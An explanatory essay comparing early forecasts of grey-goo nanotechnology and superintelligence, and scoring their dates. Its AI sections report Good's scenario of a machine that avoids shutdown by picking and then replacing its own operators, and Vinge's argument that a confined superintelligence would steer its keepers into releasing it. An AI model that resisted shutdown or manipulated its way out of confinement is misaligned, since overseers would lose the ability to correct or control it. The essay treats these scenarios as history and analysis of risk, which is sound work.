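# Nanotechnology and AI: two risks forecast from technology trends, and why only one became a field

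## What were the two warnings, and why compare them?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building things with molecular-scale machines that would guide chemical reactions to chosen positions. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape control and destroy the living world. Around the same time, a few mathematicians, roboticists and novelists warned that computers would come to exceed human intelligence, and that people might then lose control of their future or die out. Nobody had built either kind of machine, so these writers were extrapolating from the chemistry and computing of their day.

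No one has built runaway molecular machines, and concern about them largely faded during the 2000s, while concern about AI grew into a research field and a matter of government policy.

### Molecular machines and grey goo

The ribosome, which makes proteins in every living cell, is a machine of roughly the sort Drexler had in mind. The cell copies a gene into a strand of messenger RNA, and the ribosome moves along the strand three chemical letters at a time. Each triplet determines which amino acid joins the growing chain, which then folds into a working protein. The same ribosome makes a different protein when given a different strand, so it is programmable much as a machine tool is. Its volume is about that of a cube 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) on a side. Robert Freitas, who studied possible medical uses of molecular machines, called it "the only freely programmable nanoscale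 assembler already in existence" in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

Drexler argued in a 1981 paper that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them as parts for more capable devices, and so work towards "molecular machinery able to position reactive groups to atomic precision". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) treat the ribosome as the best-known natural example of such machinery. Ribosomes can only string amino acids together, and they work in water.

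An assembler is a hypothetical molecular machine that people could program to build many kinds of structure, including copies of itself. It would work by mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules mixed in solution react when they happen to collide. An assembler would instead hold a molecule against one spot on the workpiece, and pushing it there could supply energy for the reaction. As Freitas and Merkle point out, Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Some readers still thought an assembler could make anything, and Drexler used the phrase "universal assembler" in a section heading.

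An assembler's arm would need a stream of instructions, as a ribosome needs messenger RNA. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas described a design in which an outside source broadcasts the instructions as sound, electrical or chemical signals. These assemblers would stop when the broadcast stopped. The alarming version would carry its own instructions, as a bacterium carries its DNA, and would get its raw materials and energy from its surroundings.

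Grey goo is the scenario in which self-replicating machines escape control and consume living matter to copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that would out-compete real ones and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler used the name to emphasize that something able to obliterate life might be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. Freitas and Merkle trace writers' worries about self-reproducing machines back to the 1910s, and credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators.

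Drexler's picture of the technology soon changed. His early work took biology as its model and so focused on self-replication, according to *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, from the Foresight Institute, which he founded to prepare society for the technology. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, instead described a nanofactory, a fixed installation in which small organic molecules would pass through ten stages of progressively larger machines and be joined into larger and larger parts. According to the summary in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the factory would take about an hour to make an object of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across. A popular book that Drexler co-wrote, whose opening chapter is Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, offers the analogy of an automated factory full of conveyor belts and swinging robot arms. This narrower proposal was later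 called atomically precise manufacturing, or APM.

A nanofactory would not roam in search of food, but Drexler argued that one could quickly make another. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, warns that even without grey goo, a state or group with a very small industrial base could design new weapons and produce them cheaply in large numbers.

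Most people who now work in "nanotechnology" work on something other than Drexler's proposal. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the word as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covers carbon nanotubes and much ordinary materials science. This work doesn't involve programmable machinery for building large objects. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments that molecular nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could cause a global catastrophe, but of no such arguments about other forms of nanotechnology. The success and safety of products like stain-resistant fabrics are therefore not evidence about whether Drexler's proposal would work or be dangerous.

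### Superintelligence and unintended goals

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The main worry is that it could harm people without hating them. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. More computing power helps with the problem, computers need matter, and nobody had given the machine a reason to leave the Earth alone. Bostrom attributed the disaster to the designers' mistake of letting a subgoal replace the goal that mattered. The example assumes that great intelligence would bring the power to do such a thing, as Bostrom openly stated.

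People use "AI risk" for many things, including biased software and lost jobs. In this comparison with grey goo, it means a catastrophe caused by very capable AI, especially AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

In 1970 the British statistician I. J. Good described how the machine might avoid being switched off. If it advised its owners on staffing, it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a history of these ideas that Luke Muehlhauser wrote under a pen name, reproduces the passage.

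### The first statements, 1959 to 2000

Both lines of thought have a landmark in 1959. On 29 December, the physicist Richard Feynman told the American Physical Society, meeting at Caltech, that he wanted to discuss "manipulating and controlling things on a small scale". Caltech Archives' *A Feynman Fiftieth* (2009) commemorates the talk. In an extract on *Richard Feynman's Talk at Caltech in 1959*, a page from the Japanese materials institute NIMS, he spoke of a field in which "an enormous amount can be done in principle". The published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), carries the description "An invitation to enter a new field of physics".

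That same year, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Others had feared machines before him. Muehlhauser's timeline begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged the destruction of every machine, and includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines eventually "to take control".

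Good set out the argument at length in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary maker James Barrat noticed that writers who quote the passage often drop this condition.

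Good's paper was still hopeful. He opened it by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, however, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat unearthed the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

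*Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986. Two years later Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, in which he foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny", according to a collection of his quotations. He was recommending this future more than warning against it. He accepted that machines as clever as people would threaten human existence, but argued that a culture that held back from building them would eventually fall to a virus, an asteroid or some other accident.

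The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He based this forecast chiefly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He did not think governments could prevent this outcome, because he argued that any advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

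Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, then brought both dangers to a wide public. He had written software that many engineers used, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an opponent of technology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story in the magazine *Wired*, treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. He feared that knowledge alone would let an individual or a small group use these technologies to cause destruction on the scale of a war, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Markoff (2000) reported the essay as news on the day the magazine went on sale, describing Joy as "an unlikely prophet", and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*,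 still called it controversial in October.

Joy had raised ethical concerns about nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but dropped the subject after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy took that as a sign that assemblers were coming. He also expected molecular electronics to keep computers improving for another thirty years, long enough to supply the computing power for Moravec's robots. His two forecasts were therefore less independent than they look, since both relied on the same reported advance.

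Joy and Bostrom also described the danger from AI differently. Joy feared a robot species that would make evolved copies of itself and displace people, whereas the machine in Bostrom's example does not need to reproduce. Joy's fear about AI resembled his fear that replicators would displace plants and bacteria.

### One circle of writers and readers

Joy joined two subjects that were already linked. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on artificial intelligence and a foreword by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, also had an early dispute with Vinge over how to control a superintelligence. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming and that it threatened people, but thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine its results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement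 was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

The readers overlapped too. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a version of Vinge's essay in its Winter 1993 issue. It had earlier run *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), a sceptical article on Drexler's followers that already contained the phrase "cult of Nanotechnology".

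As late as 2002, Bostrom, who took both dangers seriously, ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a list of sudden disasters that might end intelligent life. The list was roughly in order of probability, with nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but it shows how the risks looked to a careful person at the time. AI later received more attention than nanotechnology.

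The comparison is interesting because the same people, reasoning in a similar way, issued both warnings, and one of them now looks to many readers like a false alarm. *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo* (2025), a blog essay, opens by describing Drexler's book in terms that a reader would take to be about AI: runaway feedback, evolution beyond human control, and a choice between getting on board and being left behind. Its author suspects that feedback loops, whether machines that build machines or programs that write better programs, appeal to a certain kind of mind, and that this appeal makes hidden assumptions easy to overlook. Joy's critics were quick to compare his warning with earlier forecasts. Brown and Duguid, in their reply to him, recalled the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse.

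### Three claims in one forecast

Grey goo and hostile superintelligence are both extrapolated risks, meaning dangers inferred from where a technology seems to be heading, before the dangerous version exists. Such a forecast makes three claims: a capability claim that people can build the technology, a date claim about when they will, and a hazard claim that it will do great harm once they have. Joy's article makes all three claims about each technology.

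| | Assemblers | Intelligent robots |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | Molecular machines can build almost any product, and copies of themselves | Machines can equal human intelligence, then make evolved copies of themselves |
| Date claim | The enabling breakthrough is likely within 20 years, so by about 2020 | Possible by 2030 |
| Hazard claim | Escaped replicators could destroy the biosphere | A robot species could replace humanity |

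These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but is very weak evidence about whether such a machine is possible. A hazard claim can also weaken while the capability claim survives. In 2004, for example, Drexler argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, a change of emphasis reported in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

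Much of the early case for both technologies was a feasibility argument, which uses known physical law to show that something can be built but leaves open how and when. The examples came from nature. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build from coded instructions, but only with soft, wet parts, whereas Drexler's later designs were rigid and dry. For AI the example was the brain, which proves that matter can think but not that engineers can make matter think better. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue. Their estimates of how far the largest computers of the day fell short of the brain's raw power ranged from a factor of a thousand or less to a factor of ten billion.

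## What exactly was extrapolated, and how did the dates turn out?

Drexler and Moravec both reasoned from things that existed to machines that did not. People call both methods extrapolation, but only Moravec's gives a date. Drexler used the molecular machinery of living cells and the known laws of physics to work out what a better machine could do if somebody built it. Moravec took the price of computing, which had been falling for most of a century, and projected when a cheap computer would match a human brain.

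### From living cells to tougher machines

*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a reissue of Drexler's 1986 book, began with machines that cells already contain. Bacteria swim using a reversible, variable-speed motor that turns a corkscrew-shaped propeller. Molecular biologists had separated the ribosome into its more than fifty protein and RNA molecules, then recombined these in test tubes to form working ribosomes. They had also used loose proteins and DNA to assemble working T4 viruses, which inject DNA into bacteria much like a syringe. These experiments mattered to the argument because the machines formed through ordinary chemistry, outside living cells.

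Engineers could already use some of this machinery by writing their own DNA sequences and having bacteria make the corresponding proteins. The drug company Eli Lilly was selling human insulin made this way. But nobody knew how to design a large protein that would fold into a chosen shape. Drexler thought this obstacle was smaller than it looked. Biochemists were trying to predict how natural proteins fold, which was hard because those proteins had not evolved to be predictable. A designer could use only proteins that fold predictably, and researchers had already done this with chains of a few dozen amino acids.

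Drexler proposed starting with protein machines and using them to build tougher ones, because protein machines "quit when dried, freeze when chilled, and cook when heated". An enzyme-like machine might grow a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms to one small spot, layer by layer. Machines made of stiffer material could then build even better machines, much as people had used metal tools to make better ones.

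Drexler argued that nothing in this sequence breaks a physical law, but he also wrote that "tiny manipulators will be useful and they will be built". Physics cannot support the prediction that they will be built. Drexler supported it with "the pressures of world competition" and the example of genetic engineering, which some geneticists had called impossible in 1959 and which had since become an industry. The example shows that experts can wrongly dismiss a technology, but it gives no reason to think that useful and possible machines generally get built within a lifetime.

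### What *Nanosystems* calculated

Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* gives a quantitative analysis of the stiff, dry machines at the end of this sequence. It starts with heat, friction, placement errors and radiation damage, then covers bearings, gears, pumps and computers, and then combines these parts into a factory. Only the last two chapters discuss how anyone might reach the stage of building such machines.

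The treatment of heat gives an idea of the method. Every part of a machine jiggles because of its temperature, and an arm that jiggles too much will put a molecule in the wrong place. For a part held in position as if by a spring, standard physics gives the typical displacement σ as

σ = √(kT / s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and s the stiffness of the spring. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a displacement of about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. A stiffness a hundred times lower gives 0.2 nanometres, which is about the width of an atom and too much for reliable chemistry. This is why Drexler wanted rigid machines. He told Open Philanthropy that a soft device made of biological molecules and working in liquid could build to a resolution of about a nanometre, but that thermal motion would stop it from placing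 small molecules accurately.

The book's introduction lists devices and capabilities that "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable", a phrase that a 1999 review on the technology site Slashdot quotes. Four entries, as Open Philanthropy reproduces them, give the flavour:

- mechanosynthesis at more than a million operations per second in each device
- assembly of one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes
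- computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second for each watt of power
- production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds

These figures depend on one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, a single device working at a million operations per second would need about 1.6 trillion years to make a one-kilogram object. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about five million billion devices working at once. A production system that doubled every 10,000 seconds could supply them, since it would grow about a thousandfold in 28 hours, given enough materials and power.

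The factory would also need to join the devices' tiny products together, which it would do in ten stages. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler put ten levels between a car and its molecules, with each level joining a thousand pieces into one. Ten such levels would require 10³⁰ starting pieces, which is more than the number of atoms in a car.

All these numbers were calculated from designs, because nobody had a factory to measure. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that a misprint in the list overstated the strength of its materials by a factor of a billion. In a 2006 review, the US National Academy of Sciences judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds and error rates such systems would attain.

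*Nanosystems* has a section titled "Development time: some considerations", which uses a procedure Drexler called backward chaining. He started from the finished factory and asked what simpler system could build it, then what could build that system, and so on until he reached things that chemists might attempt. In the order they would be built, the stages are molecular blocks that come together by random motion, machines that work in solution, and machines that make diamond-like materials in an inert environment. Such a chain can show that a route exists and in what order its stages must come, but predicting a date also requires knowing how long each stage will take and whether anybody will pay for it.

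The economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepted much of Drexler's picture of the eventual technology, including far faster retooling and factories not much bigger than their products. But he objected that Drexler's method, "exploratory engineering", gives little indication of how fast these capacities will arrive.

### The curve of shrinking parts

Writers who forecast nanotechnology from a trend usually pointed to miniaturisation. The essay *Nanotechnology Gets Real* says that machines "just keep getting smaller and smaller and smaller" and presents molecular machinery as the next step. Eisenhart (1992) similarly opened an interview with Drexler, *Nanotechnology Separating Myth From Reality*, by forecasting that technology would keep "scaling down" until people controlled matter as finely as biology does, and that a desktop appliance could then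 make anything.

The finest details on a computer chip measured about 3 micrometres in the mid-1970s and were approaching 0.1 micrometres by 1996. But manufacturers made those chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon and adding or removing material in bulk. Making smaller transistors this way brings nobody closer to building an arm that can hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot. Drexler himself classed both flint axes and silicon chips as "bulk technology", because making either means handling atoms in huge numbers, and he noted that each transistor of the day still held trillions of atoms.

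So the curve people cited measured progress in the older style of manufacturing. The forecasters had no curve for assemblers, which would have tracked something like how many molecules a machine could place in an hour, or how often it misplaced one. But shrinking components also made computers faster and cheaper, so the same trend was direct evidence for Moravec's forecast about AI.

### From the retina to the brain

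In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its job fairly well, and robot-vision researchers had written programs that did something similar. He could therefore estimate the computing needed for the retina's work, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

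Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the match result consistent with his estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and a different guess would have fitted a different estimate of the brain.

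The date then came from the price of computing. Going from 1,000 to 100 million MIPS is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. According to Moravec, computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

| Time for one doubling | Years needed for a factor of 100,000 | Arrival, counting from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
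| 12 months | 17 | 2015 |
| 18 months | 25 | 2023 |
| 24 months | 33 | 2031 |

The 1,000 MIPS in this sum is the requirement for a retina, but AI programs of 1998 had about 500 MIPS, which adds one more doubling. Moravec also wanted the full 100 million MIPS in a machine costing about $1,000. He concluded that home computers would have it "before 2030".

A date obtained this way depends much more on the pace of doubling, as the table shows, than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching the brain took ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, the date would slip by only three to five years at the two faster rates. Moravec knew that industry experts were again predicting an end to the trend. He replied that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, and that progress then sped up.

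Both forecasts contain a doubling time. Moravec's was for computers that people had bought at known prices, but the 10,000 seconds in *Nanosystems* was for a production system that nobody knew how to build. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, a computer as efficient as the one in *Nanosystems* could do the work of a human brain on a hundredth of a watt.

### Does enough computing produce intelligence?

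Moravec's calculation gives a date only for the hardware. To predict intelligent machines, he also had to assume that AI improves at roughly the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He stated this assumption in his abstract, but it is easy to overlook among the calculations.

His evidence came largely from machine vision. A 1 MIPS computer could track a white line, and a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to pick out objects in clutter, but admitted that "the data fades there". He attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers, short of money, stayed at around 1 MIPS throughout. Once their computers began to double in power every year, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across country.

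This record makes it likely that a shortage of computing had held AI back, but it doesn't settle whether more computing would be enough. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already sufficient and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's joke that building intelligent machines would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, trends in the price of computing could not be used to predict when intelligent machines would arrive, because nobody can predict when the missing ideas will come.

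Hanson also challenged the premise in an exchange published with the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), asking whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the typical researcher's, then a field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Moravec accepted that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast machines, a second requirement for which he had no price curve.

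Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, also took his dates from the hardware trend. He wrote of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge was more cautious than Moravec about software. He expected false starts and thought that self-aware machines might not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

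Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast was wrong. A minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed. If they were right, he wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. Computing power kept growing well past that decade. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued from similar estimates of the brain's computing power that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the new century.

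### The predicted dates and December 2026

Drexler's supporters were reluctant to name years, so the nanotechnology dates come from scattered remarks. The magazine Compute! (1987) reported that Drexler expected the breakthrough in 20 years, give or take a decade or two. The Foresight Institute later recalled that in 1994 he advised people counting on the benefits to plan on waiting 20 years and people worried about a competitor to plan on 10, and that he called both figures conservative. The institute also collected later dates from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the science historian James Burke.

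Whether the dates forecast for AI were right depends on the threshold. By December 2026 AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They still made mistakes on questions people find easy. They had reached or passed human level on many tasks, but nobody had built a superintelligence.

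| Forecast | What was to arrive, and when | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nanotechnology** | | |
| Drexler, 1987, in Compute! | The breakthrough in about 2007, or 2027 at the outside | Not built; central date missed |
| Drexler, 1994, recalled by the Foresight Institute | Planning dates of 2004 and 2014 | Not built by either date |
| Joy, 2000 | Enabling breakthrough for assemblers, likely by about 2020 | Missed |
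| Kurzweil, 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology, most likely in 2025 | Missed |
| Burke, 2013 | Machines that can make anything, common by 2042 | Not built; date still ahead |
| **AI** | | |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | Missed; no superintelligence since |
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence, perhaps in the 1980s | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Human level or better on many tasks; no superintelligence; four years left |
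| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | No superintelligence; date still ahead |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware equal to the brain in home computers before 2030 | Date still ahead |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines equal to people at every skill by about 2048 | Human level on many tasks, not all; date still ahead |
| Joy, 2000 | Robots as intelligent as people, possible by 2030 | Human level on many tasks, not all; date still ahead |

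Moravec has two rows for 1998 because his paper gives two dates that are easy to confuse, one for when the hardware would be ready and one for when computers would match the hardest human abilities. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The lowlands, such as arithmetic, had flooded long ago, and the water had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected them to flood "within another half century", about twenty years after the hardware was ready.

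The four nanotechnology forecasts made between 1987 and 2005 each put the technology about 20 years away, taking the longer of Drexler's two planning figures. James Lewis noticed this pattern when he wrote about the forecasts for the Foresight Institute in about 2018, and asked whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future". He saw no sign then that anyone was close to perfecting the technology, though he thought several lines of work were making promising progress towards early and very limited prototypes.

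Moravec's early dates slipped as well. By his own account, he thought in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply enough computing in about ten years. In his 1978 paper, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought the gap could close in ten years. By the end of the decade he was saying 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the mid-1980s he gave up on special projects and plotted the falling cost of computing instead. This gave him a date of 2020 or 2030, which did not slip further.

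His forecast stayed at about 2030 even though he made the target much harder to reach. In his 1998 book, he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by neuron count, which raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. He also cut the price of the computer from $10,000 to $1,000. Together these changes required nearly seven more doublings of computing power per dollar, but the newest price data showed computing getting cheaper faster than before, so the date did not move. He had published his steps and the price data behind them, so anyone who found this cancellation convenient could redo the calculation, unlike with a forecast of "20 years, give or take a decade or two".

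Several of the forecasts were conditional, which makes them hard to score. Moravec's forecast for 1984 depended on an Apollo-scale project that never happened, so the missed date proves little. Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that atomically precise manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three people interviewed expected it later. The decade has passed without the technology arriving, but that counts against Drexler and Phoenix's forecast only if the investment and agreement came.

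Moravec wrongly expected intelligent machines to arrive only once $1,000 computers were powerful enough. In 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use them for AI, and asked why anyone would tie up such a machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive humans were available. The companies that built the AI systems of the 2020s did not wait for $1,000 computers, and spent billions of dollars on data centres. Moravec had predicted in the same paper that large computers would do the training and that developers would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. Such copying removes his reason for waiting, because it lets one expensive computer yield far more than one ersatz human.

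## Could self-replicating machines have consumed the living world?

Drexler warned in 1986 that if someone built machines that could copy themselves from whatever they found outdoors, those machines might destroy the living world within days. That would depend on how fast they multiplied outside a laboratory and whether people noticed in time to stop them.

### Thirty-six doublings

Drexler estimated that a replicator with several arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms. In the passage from *Engines of Creation* that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he assumed a billion atoms to leave a wide margin for error. If it placed a million atoms per second, such a machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), roughly as fast as a bacterium under good conditions.

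Each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and its copies do the same, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

A machine of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so 69 billion of them would together weigh only one to two milligrams. They would reach a ton after about 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day". If the doubling continued, they would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours.

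That last result is impossible, since the machines can't weigh more than the material they are made from. Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, with its materials and energy already supplied. A replicator in a forest would have to find both, break down wood and leaves, travel to fresh supplies and get rid of its waste heat.

### Food, elements and distance

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to quantify these limits. "Ecophagy" was his word for eating the environment. He wrote the paper soon after Joy's article appeared, while working for Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers.

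Freitas began with the smallest machine that could plausibly copy itself. Drexler had designed a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that could carry out about a million operations per second. Freitas gave his replicator two of these arms and a simple computer, and estimated that it would need at least 70 million atoms, giving it about the same mass as the smallest cells thought able to live independently. It might copy itself in about 100 seconds. The arms could perhaps move a hundred times faster, but they would run much hotter and make more mistakes, so he thought copying in one second was probably unachievable.

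Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon and weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in all. Freitas assumed machines built mostly of carbon, which could use up about 23% of that weight. The time to grow from a starting mass M₀ to a final mass M is

t = τ ln(M / M₀)

where τ is the copying time and ln is the natural logarithm. With a copying time of 100 seconds and a single machine at the start, the answer is about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that each new part starts work before its machine is complete. If every machine had to be finished first, the population would need about 109 doublings, which would take three hours.

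Living matter would be useful to replicators because it supplies both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock has roughly a thousandth as much carbon by weight and very little usable energy. But living matter is short of some elements used in Drexler's designs. Sulphur makes up as much as 8% of the weight of those designs but only 0.2% of the human body, so a machine limited by its sulphur supply might take about 40 times as long to copy itself. Designers could probably reduce other shortages by choosing different materials.

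Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from much simpler replicators that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would spread them along the roads. They would wreck a good deal of infrastructure, but he estimated that the world's asphalt weighed only 0.6% as much as its living things.

Distance would seriously slow replicators that escaped from one place. Drifting on winds of 10 metres per second, they would need about 30 days to cover the Earth. In a discussion of the paper on the Extropians mailing list, Michael Lorrey (2000) pointed out that crowding would slow them too, since machines in the middle of a colony would have no material left to consume. If only the edge of a colony can grow, its area increases roughly with the square of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling.

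Someone trying to cause a disaster could get around this limit by scattering the machines before they began to multiply. In Freitas's formula, the travel time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, so a million evenly spaced sites would cut 30 days to about 40 minutes. Ray Kurzweil's essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* similarly calculates that, once the machines were in place, each would need only about 50 doublings, or about 90 minutes, to multiply a thousand trillionfold.

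### Fast growth makes heat

Freitas considered waste heat a more restrictive limit. Building a machine from living matter means breaking and making many chemical bonds, and most of the energy used ends up as heat. He assumed the process would take 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for ordinary methods in designs that did not prioritize saving energy. If replicators converted the last half of the living world in 100 seconds, they would release heat thousands of times faster than the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and the remaining living matter would burn before they could convert it.

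To find how fast they could go, Freitas used the standard formula for a warm body losing heat to space:

P(machines) + P(sunlight) = 4πR²εσT⁴

The left-hand side is the power arriving at the surface. On the right, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For any chosen temperature, the formula gives the rate at which the machines may produce heat. Dividing the total heat of conversion by this rate gives the time they need.

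Without replicators, the average temperature in this simple model is 281 kelvins, or 8°C. Freitas took a rise of about 4 degrees as roughly the point at which climate scientists would notice immediately. That rise leaves room for about 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, around a thousand times the power that humanity used in 2000. His times for the last doubling, converted here from seconds, depend heavily on how efficient the machines are:

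| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C, a rise of 4 degrees | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C, when water boils | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The 19-month entry is the source of the paper's best-known result, that replicators causing only 4 degrees of warming would need about 20 months to consume the living world. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and so be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that every scenario he had examined appeared to allow early detection, and therefore a defence, if people kept watch.

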